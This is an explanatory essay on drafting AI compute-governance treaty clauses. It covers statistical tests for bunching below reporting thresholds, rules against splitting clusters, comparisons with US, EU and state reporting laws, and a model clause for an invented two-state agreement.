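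Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, finds it technically possible for developers to split large training runs across clusters that each fall below a proposed reporting line. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, call dividing a run to avoid oversight "compute structuring" and are unsure how likely anyone is to attempt it.

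### A statistical test for bunching

With enough quantities, an inspectorate can test for bunching. The economist Justin McCrary published a widely used method in 2008. It divides the data into narrow bins, fits a smooth line to the counts on each side of the threshold, and compares the heights of the two lines where they meet it:

gap = ln(height just above the threshold) − ln(height just below it)

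Without manipulation, the gap should be close to zero. McCrary tried the method on votes in the US House of Representatives, where party leaders can count votes in advance and withdraw a bill that would lose. Far more bills passed narrowly than failed narrowly. He found no comparable gap in House elections, where candidates have no such control over the result.

Suppose an inspectorate knows the size of every cluster in many countries, including clusters below the reporting line of 10,000. This invented dataset groups the clusters by size into bins that are each 10% wide.

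| Size in H100-equivalents | Clusters found | Clusters expected from a smooth trend |
|---|---|---|
| 6,830 to 7,510 | 20 | 20 |
| 7,510 to 8,260 | 19 | 19 |
| 8,260 to 9,090 | 18 | 18 |
| 9,090 to 10,000 | 31 | 17 |
| 10,000 to 11,000 | 7 | 16 |
| 11,000 to 12,100 | 11 | 15 |
| 12,100 to 13,310 | 13 | 14 |
| 13,310 to 14,640 | 13 | 13 |

There are 14 more clusters than expected just below the line and 14 fewer above it. A simplified version of the test uses only the two bins next to the line:

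gap = ln(7) − ln(31) = −1.49

standard error ≈ √(1/7 + 1/31) = 0.42

The gap is 3.6 standard errors from zero. If a cluster near the line were almost equally likely to fall on either side, chance would produce a split this uneven less than one time in 5,000.

The test can't show which operators avoided the line. Going by the trend, 17 of the 31 clusters in the crowded bin would have been there anyway, so any one of them is more likely to be innocent than not. The test also can't distinguish operators who really stayed below the line from those who split their clusters or reported false figures, and a careful operator could escape it by choosing sizes well below the line. The result is still a reason to inspect the crowded bin more often.

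The inspectorate also has to rule out other reasons for a jump. Thresholds and estimates both tend to be round numbers. In Pakistan, almost 60% of self-employed people reported their income in whole thousands. Kleven and Waseem corrected for this by measuring how many people chose round numbers that had no tax consequence, such as 250,000 rupees. An inspectorate could check for a similar peak just below 20,000 H100-equivalents. If the parties move the reporting line, it could also check whether the bunching moves with it.

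#### The data the test needs

The inspectorate cannot run the test if the regime collects only flags, because it can't tell whether a cluster below the line is at 9,900 or at 500. Ranges would work if they were narrow near the line, for example 9,000 to 10,000 and 10,000 to 11,000, but half-decade ranges would be too wide.

A register of quantities also cannot show a peak just below the reporting line if it starts at that line, because it has no data on smaller clusters. The inspectorate would need to get their sizes from a one-time census, sales records or its own estimates. Errors in those estimates would spread a narrow peak over several bins and make it harder to find.

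The test is least useful in an agreement with few parties. State A has two clusters between 9,090 and 10,000 and none between 10,000 and 11,000. If each had an even chance of falling on either side, both would fall below the line a quarter of the time. There would have to be at least five clusters near the line, all below it, before the probability of such a result dropped under 5%. Training runs near a limit are likely to be even rarer. Two great powers in an agreement would mostly have to judge each case on its own evidence. They could use the density test as a check on private operators if there are enough of them.

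### Rules against splitting and what they cost

A drafter can make splitting harder in several ways. This table shows what each would do to State A's three small clusters.

| Rule | Clusters of 9,800 and 9,500 | Cluster of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting line at 10,000 only | Off the register | Off the register |
| Reporting line halved to 5,000 | On the register | Off the register |
| Combine clusters under common control | On the register if they share an owner | On the register if it shares that owner |
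| Combine clusters used jointly | On the register if they have worked together | On the register if it worked with them |
| Report all small clusters if they total more than 20,000 | On the register | On the register |
| Also count memory | Depends on the chips | Depends on the chips |
| Ban on breaking up clusters | On the register if inspectors prove evasion | Unaffected unless it was part of a larger cluster |

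#### Lower reporting lines

The simplest remedy is a reporting line far below the limit. The MIRI draft's reporting line for training runs is 1% of its limit, so a developer would have to split a run at the limit into about 100 parts to avoid reporting any of them.

Lowering the reporting line brings in many more parties. If the number of clusters above the line doubles each time the line is halved, lowering it from 10,000 to 1,000 H100-equivalents means ten times as many clusters to report. Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement to become more expensive as thresholds fall, because more actors can break the agreement. Smaller hidden clusters are also harder to find, which is partly why Scher and colleagues set their line no lower than 16 H100-equivalents.

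Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer for a related problem. An inspectorate may check declared clusters and search for undeclared ones separately, and in each case ignore anything too small to matter. A party could then hide slightly less than the threshold in both places, and the two amounts together would be a serious violation. Halving the threshold for each check prevents this. The same arithmetic applies to splitting:

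reporting line needed = amount that matters ÷ number of parts to guard against

Halving the line to 5,000 ensures that two unregistered clusters can't total more than 10,000, but three could still reach almost 15,000. Guarding against a split into ten parts would require lowering the line to 1,000. A buffer therefore protects well against crude splitting but becomes burdensome when a party is willing to manage many sites.

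#### Combining clusters and counting totals

An agreement can treat several clusters as one if the same owner controls them or if they work together. Small independent operators then stay off the register. American banks similarly combine a customer's cash transactions.

Common control is hard to define fairly across different political systems. If a government owns or directs most of its country's data centres, a common-control rule could count them all as one cluster, while those of private companies in the other country would be counted separately. Ownership can also hide who uses the chips, since one developer may rent from several companies. A rule based on joint use avoids both problems, but inspectors need network and workload records from clusters that are not on the register. Kryś and colleagues warn that a divided run will be hard to detect unless cloud providers share information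 with each other, which means sharing facts about their customers.

A cumulative total needs less detail. The agreement could require a party to list its small clusters only when their combined capacity exceeds 20,000 H100-equivalents. State A's three clusters total 23,300, so it would have to list them even though nobody had shown that they worked together. This rule would burden large countries, whose many harmless small clusters would exceed any fixed total. Setting the total as a share of registered capacity would reduce that burden, but a party with a large register could then hide more. Some parties would also keep their combined capacity just below the new 20,000 line.

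#### Counting memory as well as speed

A large model needs a lot of memory, so a cluster with modest speed and unusually large memory can matter more than its speed suggests. In the invented agreement, State A's cluster of 4,000 H100-equivalents would go on the register if it had three times as much memory for its speed as a set of H100s. It would then have 960,000 gigabytes, more than the 800,000 gigabytes in 10,000 H100s.

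Rahman recommended adding a memory line to MIRI's proposal, and the draft now has one. He estimates that it would raise the cost of an illicit model of 10^25 FLOP by roughly half and require about five times as many sites, giving inspectors and whistleblowers more chances to notice. Splitting would still be possible. The burden on others should be low, since ordinary research workstations and standard eight-chip servers stay below the line. The main drawbacks are that some scientific or commercial clusters would have to register because of their memory, and that the parties would have to update two lines as chips change.

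#### Banning the breakup of clusters

The MIRI draft also directly forbids parties to "disaggregate, conceal, or otherwise reassign chips" in order to evade the duty to place clusters in declared facilities, or to stop a set of chips from counting as a cluster. Chips outside those facilities may stay there only if nobody combines them into a larger cluster, moves them between sites to defeat monitoring, or uses them for prohibited training.

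This wording clearly covers a party that takes an existing cluster apart, but it may not cover one that builds two smaller clusters from the start, as State A may have done. A drafter could add "or plan, acquire or install chips in separate clusters" to the list of prohibited acts.

Purpose would still be hard to prove. The agreement could shift part of the burden of proof by requiring an explanation when one owner installs two or more clusters within 10% of the line in the same year. State A, for example, would have to show its electricity contracts. Innocent operators would then have to keep planning records, and some would have none. Given the American experience with cash deposits, it would be wise to respond to a poor explanation first by requiring registration, and to impose penalties only when there is other evidence of evasion.

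#### Random checks below the line

Inspectors can also visit a random sample of clusters that are not on the register. If they visit each with the same probability, the chance that they reach at least one part of a divided cluster is:

chance of reaching a part = 1 − (1 − share visited)^(number of parts)

If inspectors visit a random 10% of small clusters a year, the chance that they visit at least one part of a divided cluster is 19% for two parts, 65% for ten and 96% for thirty. Random checks therefore work best against an operator who uses many small sites, which is where lower reporting lines are weakest. An inspector who only counts the chips in State A's cluster of 9,800 will confirm that it is below the line without learning what it is part of, so the right to visit must include access to the cluster's external links and recent workloads.

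The inspectorate needs a list of small clusters from which to choose inspection sites, even if it contains only addresses and owners. Operators who owe no report would still have to admit inspectors occasionally, and each visit might expose something unrelated to compliance. Visits also take staff away from larger clusters, where a violation would be more serious.

The agreement has to grant this power explicitly. Wollmann recounts that in 2021 the European Commission began encouraging national authorities to refer mergers to it even when they fell below national notification thresholds. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that the Commission could not accept such a referral from a country that had no power to review the merger under its own law. An inspectorate that asked to see State A's cluster of 9,800 could face the same objection if the treaty mentioned only registered clusters.

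## Writing the reporting clause

The treaty has to explicitly grant the power to visit State A's small clusters and settle who reports what to whom. A drafter can use flags, ranges and quantities in the same clause.

### Two ways to combine the forms

A reporting clause can give each reader a different level of detail. State A could give its figure of 9.4 × 10^25 FLOP to the inspectorate, a range to the other party and only a flag to the public.

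If two readers get ranges, the boundaries should nest, with each coarse range made up of whole finer ones. Suppose the public gets tenfold ranges starting at powers of ten, and the other party gets tenfold ranges with boundaries at 5 × 10^24, 5 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^26. State A's two reports are then "10^25 to 10^26" and "5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^26". Anyone with both can place the run between 5 × 10^25 and 10^26, a factor of two, although each report covers a factor of ten.

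The other way is to ask every party a yes-or-no question at a reporting line, and to require numbers or records only from those that answer "yes". This spares most parties the paperwork, but if inspectors visit only the parties that answered "yes", a rival who sees them arrive knows what the party reported. Random visits to parties that answered "no" hide which answer a party gave, and also test whether the "no" was true.

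### The 2024 American proposal

The US Commerce Department proposed a rule of the trigger type in September 2024. Under the text in the Federal Register (2024), a company had to notify the department's Bureau of Industry and Security by email each quarter if it was doing either of two things, or planned to within six months:

- carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations
- acquiring or developing a cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second and internal links faster than 300 gigabits per second

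In *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security described this as "detailed reporting", but the detail would come after a notice, in the company's answers to the bureau's questions. The company would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to complete an incomplete filing, and seven days to clarify an answer.

If a company had filed a notice and later had nothing to report, it had to affirm that every quarter, but it could stop after seven affirmations in a row. A company that had never crossed either threshold did not have to file anything, so the rule required a signed statement that there was nothing to report only from companies that had previously filed a notice. The bureau expected at most 15 companies to be above the thresholds and estimated the total work at 5,000 hours a year.

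The executive order behind the rule required companies to report the total computing power of each large cluster. The rule listed topics that the bureau's questions had to cover, such as security measures, ownership of the trained model and the results of safety tests, but computing power was not among them. The bureau could have asked for it, but a drafter who wants a number should write that requirement into the text.

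The rule also did not specify a number format, so it counted "integer or floating-point operations" of any bit length. State A's cluster of 60,000 H100-equivalents performs 5.9 × 10^19 operations per second with 16-bit numbers, which is below the threshold, and 1.2 × 10^20 with 8-bit numbers, which is above it. "Theoretical maximum" suggests the faster format, but a company might have argued for the slower one.

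The rule never took effect. The notes in Counsel Stack's *FEDERAL · 15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* record that a new executive order revoked the order behind the rule on 20 January 2025, just over three months after the comment period closed. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists the rule as proposed but not finalised. The bureau ran a mandatory survey of developers in January 2024, so the government did collect some of this information once.

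### Precision by recipient in the European Union

The EU combines both methods. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model passes 10^25 FLOP or the developer learns that it will. The Commission publishes a list of the models in this higher-risk class, so the public can also learn that a model has passed the threshold. The developer must also document the computation used in training and share the documentation with the Commission's AI Office on request.

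The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which developers may sign voluntarily, includes a form for this documentation. It varies the precision by recipient:

| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Companies that build on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | At least two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
| Number of parameters | At least two significant figures | One of several ranges | One of several ranges |
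| Training time | Number of days | One of several ranges | Nothing |

The form is the closest existing model for a clause that gives each reader a different level of detail, but it has two weaknesses that a treaty should avoid. The first is that "order of magnitude" is ambiguous near the top of a tenfold range. State A's run of 9.4 × 10^25 FLOP has an order of magnitude of 10^25 if the developer reads off the exponent, and 10^26 if it rounds to the nearest power of ten. If a treaty set its limit at 10^26 FLOP, rounding would make this compliant run look like a breach. Reporting in ranges with stated boundaries avoids the problem.

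The form also calls for more precision than the Commission's own counting rules support. Those rules accept an estimate within 30% of the true figure, so the second digit means very little. A treaty should require the error margin next to the number.

### State laws and bills in Congress

California's SB 53, the state's law on advanced AI, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a report on each model they release, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that revenue matters only for the larger class of developer, both in California and under New York's RAISE Act. SB 53 does not require developers to give a compute figure or formally declare that they crossed the threshold. But any developer that publishes a report because the law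 requires it discloses that it crossed the threshold, though not by how much.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, has a similar structure. The July text would require a large developer to register with the Commerce Department before developing or operating a model above 10^26 operations. The registration form would require names, addresses, owners and contacts, but no compute figure. The department would publish the list of registered developers, which would work as a public flag.

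This kind of flag still requires a running count. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the basic duties begin on the day a developer crosses the compute line, not at the end of its financial year. A developer that doesn't keep a count during training cannot know which day that is.

The July bill has useful disclosure rules that a treaty could apply to compute logs. A developer may black out trade secrets and security details in what it publishes, but it must explain each redaction, keep the hidden text for at least five years and send the department a complete copy. Outside auditors can see everything they need, though the developer may make them read it on its premises and forbid notes or copies.

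Three stronger proposals followed in late 2026. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare a revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three would set up a regulator with power to block dangerous models. The comparison covers testing, licensing and safety standards but not compute reports. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reports and civil penalties among the SAFE AI Act's main elements, but gives no compute figure.

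One provision of the SAFE AI Act would be hard to enforce with flags alone. According to Hashim and colleagues, the regulator could set limits on how fast companies' capabilities grow, or on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is one such input. If the regulator capped its growth at, say, a doubling every year, it would need at least two quantities from each company to check compliance.

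### The drafter's choices, in order

#### Quantity and period

The clause must first define what the parties measure, because every later choice depends on it. For training, they measure the total operations in each run from its start, including those performed in earlier quarters. An annex must define which operations count. For clusters, they measure peak speed in a stated number format on a stated date. If the drafter leaves the annex for later, each party will already have chosen the interpretation that suits it.

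#### Who sees what

The drafter should then list every reader and the most precise figure each may receive. If a reader has no use for a figure, the clause should not give it to them. The inspectorate needs State A's training total to check a run at 94% of the limit, but State B's government needs only to know whether State A complied.

#### What opens the records

The clause can grant access after a "yes", a high reported number, a random draw, or a request with stated reasons. If only a "yes" triggers access, a party can avoid it by falsely answering "no", so the clause needs at least one trigger that the reporting party cannot control. A random draw is the least political trigger because nobody has to make an accusation.

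#### How long the parties keep records

Parties that report flags need to keep records longer than parties that report quantities, because a "no" from five years ago can't be checked once the logs are gone, while an old quantity can at least be compared with other evidence. The July FRONTIER Act requires developers to keep audit reports for as long as a model is in use plus five years, and signatories of the European code keep old versions of their documentation for ten years after a model's release. It makes sense to tie the retention period for compute records to the model's use too, since anyone who trains the model further needs the original total.

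Under the July bill, the government may only raise the compute threshold, so any run that was below the old threshold is also below the new one, and an old "no" stays useful. If a treaty allows the threshold to fall, the parties need the original figures to reassess old runs.

#### How the parties correct errors

The 2024 rule set deadlines for completing an incomplete filing but gave no separate procedure for correcting a complete filing that a company found to be wrong. A treaty should include one. A flag needs correcting only if the answer changes. If State B discovers that its run was 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 2.0 × 10^25, its flag is still correct. A quantity needs correcting more often, so the clause should set a tolerance, such as the error margin that the party reported.

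Parties would then be tempted to report wide margins so that no figure could turn out false. Basing the guard band on the reported margin discourages this, because a party that reports a wider margin has to stop its runs further below the limit.

#### What a false report costs

A false attestation that a party is under the limit hides the violation itself. A false quantity may be a harmless mistake or part of an attempt to make a compute account balance. The penalty should depend more on what the false report hid and whether the party knew it was false than on the form of the report. For reports on models, the July FRONTIER Act prohibits statements that a developer knows are inaccurate and excuses reasonable ones made in good faith.

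Penalties also have to be large enough:

penalty needed > gain from the false report ÷ chance of discovery

If inspectors would discover one false flag in five, the penalty has to be more than five times the gain to deter false reporting. The July bill sets a penalty of $10,000 a day for false information in a registration, or $3.65 million a year. The smallest developers that have to register spend about $333 million a year on AI, so a full year's penalty is around 1% of their AI spending. Other violations of the same section carry penalties of up to $1 million a day.

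Fines of this kind rarely work between states. A treaty can instead impose stricter verification on a party after a false report, for example by requiring quantities where a flag was enough before, or by doubling random visits. Suspension of the agreement should remain possible for a deliberate false flag at the limit, but if it is the only response, governments will hesitate to use it and small violations will go unanswered.

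### When each form suits

| Situation | Suitable report | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Total capacity far below what a run at the limit needs | Flag | A chip count can confirm it |
| Total capacity far above that | Quantity for large runs, with a full compute account | Inspectors need a figure to test |
| Trusted counters in the hardware | Flag with a cryptographic proof | Nobody else has to see the number |
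| Untrusted hardware | Quantity with an error margin | Inspectors can compare it with power use and model size |
| Two parties | Flag to the rival, quantity to the inspectorate | Each case needs its own evidence, and statistics help little |
| Many parties | Ranges or flags for most, quantities near the reporting lines | This limits the work and still lets the inspectorate test for bunching |
| Inspectorate that keeps secrets | Quantity to the inspectorate | Detail does little harm there |
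| Inspectorate that leaks | Flag, with sealed records at the site | There is less to leak |

Several of these situations usually apply at once, and they can conflict. State A has enough chips for three runs at the limit, which is a reason to report a quantity, but it may also distrust the inspectorate, which is a reason to report a flag. The conflict is limited because a party's capacity determines which records must exist and how closely inspectors must examine them, while the inspectorate's reliability determines where those records stay. State A can therefore file a flag and let inspectors read its full account on site.

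The arrangement is less convenient for the inspectors. They cannot study the figures before a visit or easily compare this year's account with last year's. If they have to travel to see every number, they will also check fewer of them.

### The danger of leaks

A government may object that any number it gives an inspectorate will eventually reach its rivals. This is a serious objection, because even reliable institutions have many people with access, and the risk adds up:

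chance of a leak = 1 − (1 − yearly chance per person)^(people × years)

Suppose each person with access has a 1% chance of leaking the figures in any year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak in ten years is 87% if 20 people have access and 26% if three do. Both are too high for a figure that a government considers vital. The 2024 rule promised companies confidentiality under a law that forbids publication unless the President finds that secrecy would harm national defence. An international inspectorate would have no comparable power to punish a foreign official who leaked the figures.

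A leaked report is also worse than a leaked estimate. If an inspector tells a journalist that State A's run was probably around 9 × 10^25 FLOP, State A can deny it, but a signed declaration of 9.4 × 10^25 FLOP is much harder to deny.

The objection is weaker for some figures than for others. Satellites already give rivals a fair estimate of State A's largest cluster, so a leak of its register entry would do little harm. Training totals become less sensitive as they age. If the compute used for the largest models keeps doubling every six months, the largest run of two years ago used one sixteenth as much compute as the largest today. But a series of old figures still shows how fast a state's training compute was growing, and State B's low total could embarrass it however old the figure is.

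Keeping the logs on site, and using range proofs where the hardware allows, would reduce the number of copies that can leak. The remaining risk is a reason to collect fewer numbers, but a state with State A's capacity can't reasonably demand that nobody ever look at its records.

### A model clause

This draft is for the invented agreement between States A and B, which limits each run to 10^26 FLOP. It assumes an inspectorate that neither government operates.

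1. **Counting.** The limit applies to each training run from its first operation. Annex A lists the operations and number formats that count, and sets the rules for further training of an existing model.
2. **Declaration.** Within 30 days after each quarter, each Party shall declare to the other Party and the Inspectorate whether, by its best estimate, every run under way in that quarter was below the limit.
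3. **Large runs.** If the estimate for a run exceeds 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the Party shall give the Inspectorate alone the estimate and its spread. If the chance of a breach is above 5%, the Inspectorate shall examine the run.
4. **Clusters.** Each Party shall register with the Inspectorate the location and capacity of every cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents, and give the other Party the location and a half-decade range. If a Party's clusters of 1,000 to 10,000 H100-equivalents total more than 20,000, it shall list them for the Inspectorate.
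5. **Records and access.** Each Party shall log all work on clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents as it happens, and send the Inspectorate a digital fingerprint of the logs every week. Inspectors may visit any such cluster, at random or for stated reasons, and read its logs on site, whatever the Party has declared.
6. **Retention.** Each Party shall keep the logs of a run for ten years, or until five years after the last use of the model, whichever is later.
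7. **Corrections.** A Party that finds an error shall correct it within 14 days. If it does so before the Inspectorate raises the matter, the error does not violate this Article. A breach of the limit remains a breach.
8. **False reports.** A Party that knowingly makes a false declaration under paragraph 2 commits a serious violation, and the other Party may suspend the agreement. After any other knowingly false report, the Party shall report quantities for all runs above 10^24 FLOP for two years.
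9. **Secrecy.** The Inspectorate shall tell the other Party only whether it has confirmed a declaration, found it false, or failed to resolve it within 60 days.

The line in paragraph 3 is half the limit because a run estimated below that point rarely exceeds the limit, even when records are poor. With a spread of 30%, a run estimated at 5 × 10^25 FLOP has about a 1% chance of being above 10^26.

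The two states would then report as follows:

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration to both readers | Every run below the limit | Every run below the limit |
| Training figure, to the Inspectorate | 9.4 × 10^25 FLOP, spread 10% | None |
| Registered capacity, to the Inspectorate | 60,000 and 20,000 | 12,000 |
| Registered capacity, to the other Party | 32,000 to 100,000 and 10,000 to 32,000 | 10,000 to 32,000 |
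| Smaller clusters, to the Inspectorate | 9,800, 9,500 and 4,000 | None |

Given State A's estimate, there is a 27% chance that the run was a breach, so the Inspectorate has to examine it. State A can resolve the case if its logs reduce the estimate's spread to about 3.8%, which would lower the chance to 5%. If it can't do that within 60 days, the Inspectorate has to tell State B that the case is unresolved. State B could then infer that the run was probably above 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP, so State A has a strong reason to keep good logs or to stop its next run earlier.

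The clause also brings State A's three smaller clusters to the Inspectorate's attention without inspectors having to prove that State A divided them on purpose. Inspectors can visit the sites of 9,800 and 9,500 and check whether they have worked together. State A could still avoid the list by reducing its smaller clusters to a total just under 20,000, or by dividing them into at least 24 sites of fewer than 1,000 each.

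State B files a flag and one register entry. Checking its flag is quick if:

FLOP carried over + most FLOP its chips could perform in the quarter < limit

With 16-bit numbers, State B meets this condition as long as any unfinished run carries over less than about 8 × 10^24 FLOP. If Annex A also allows training with 8-bit numbers, inspectors need a full account of State B's work.

If the two governments staffed the Inspectorate themselves, as in the MIRI draft, paragraph 3 would give State A's exact figure to State B's officials. To prevent that, the drafter would have to replace the figure with a cryptographic commitment and a range proof, and provide in paragraph 5 for a neutral facility to check the logs. Until that technology is ready, State A would have to accept that its rival knows how close it came to the limit.
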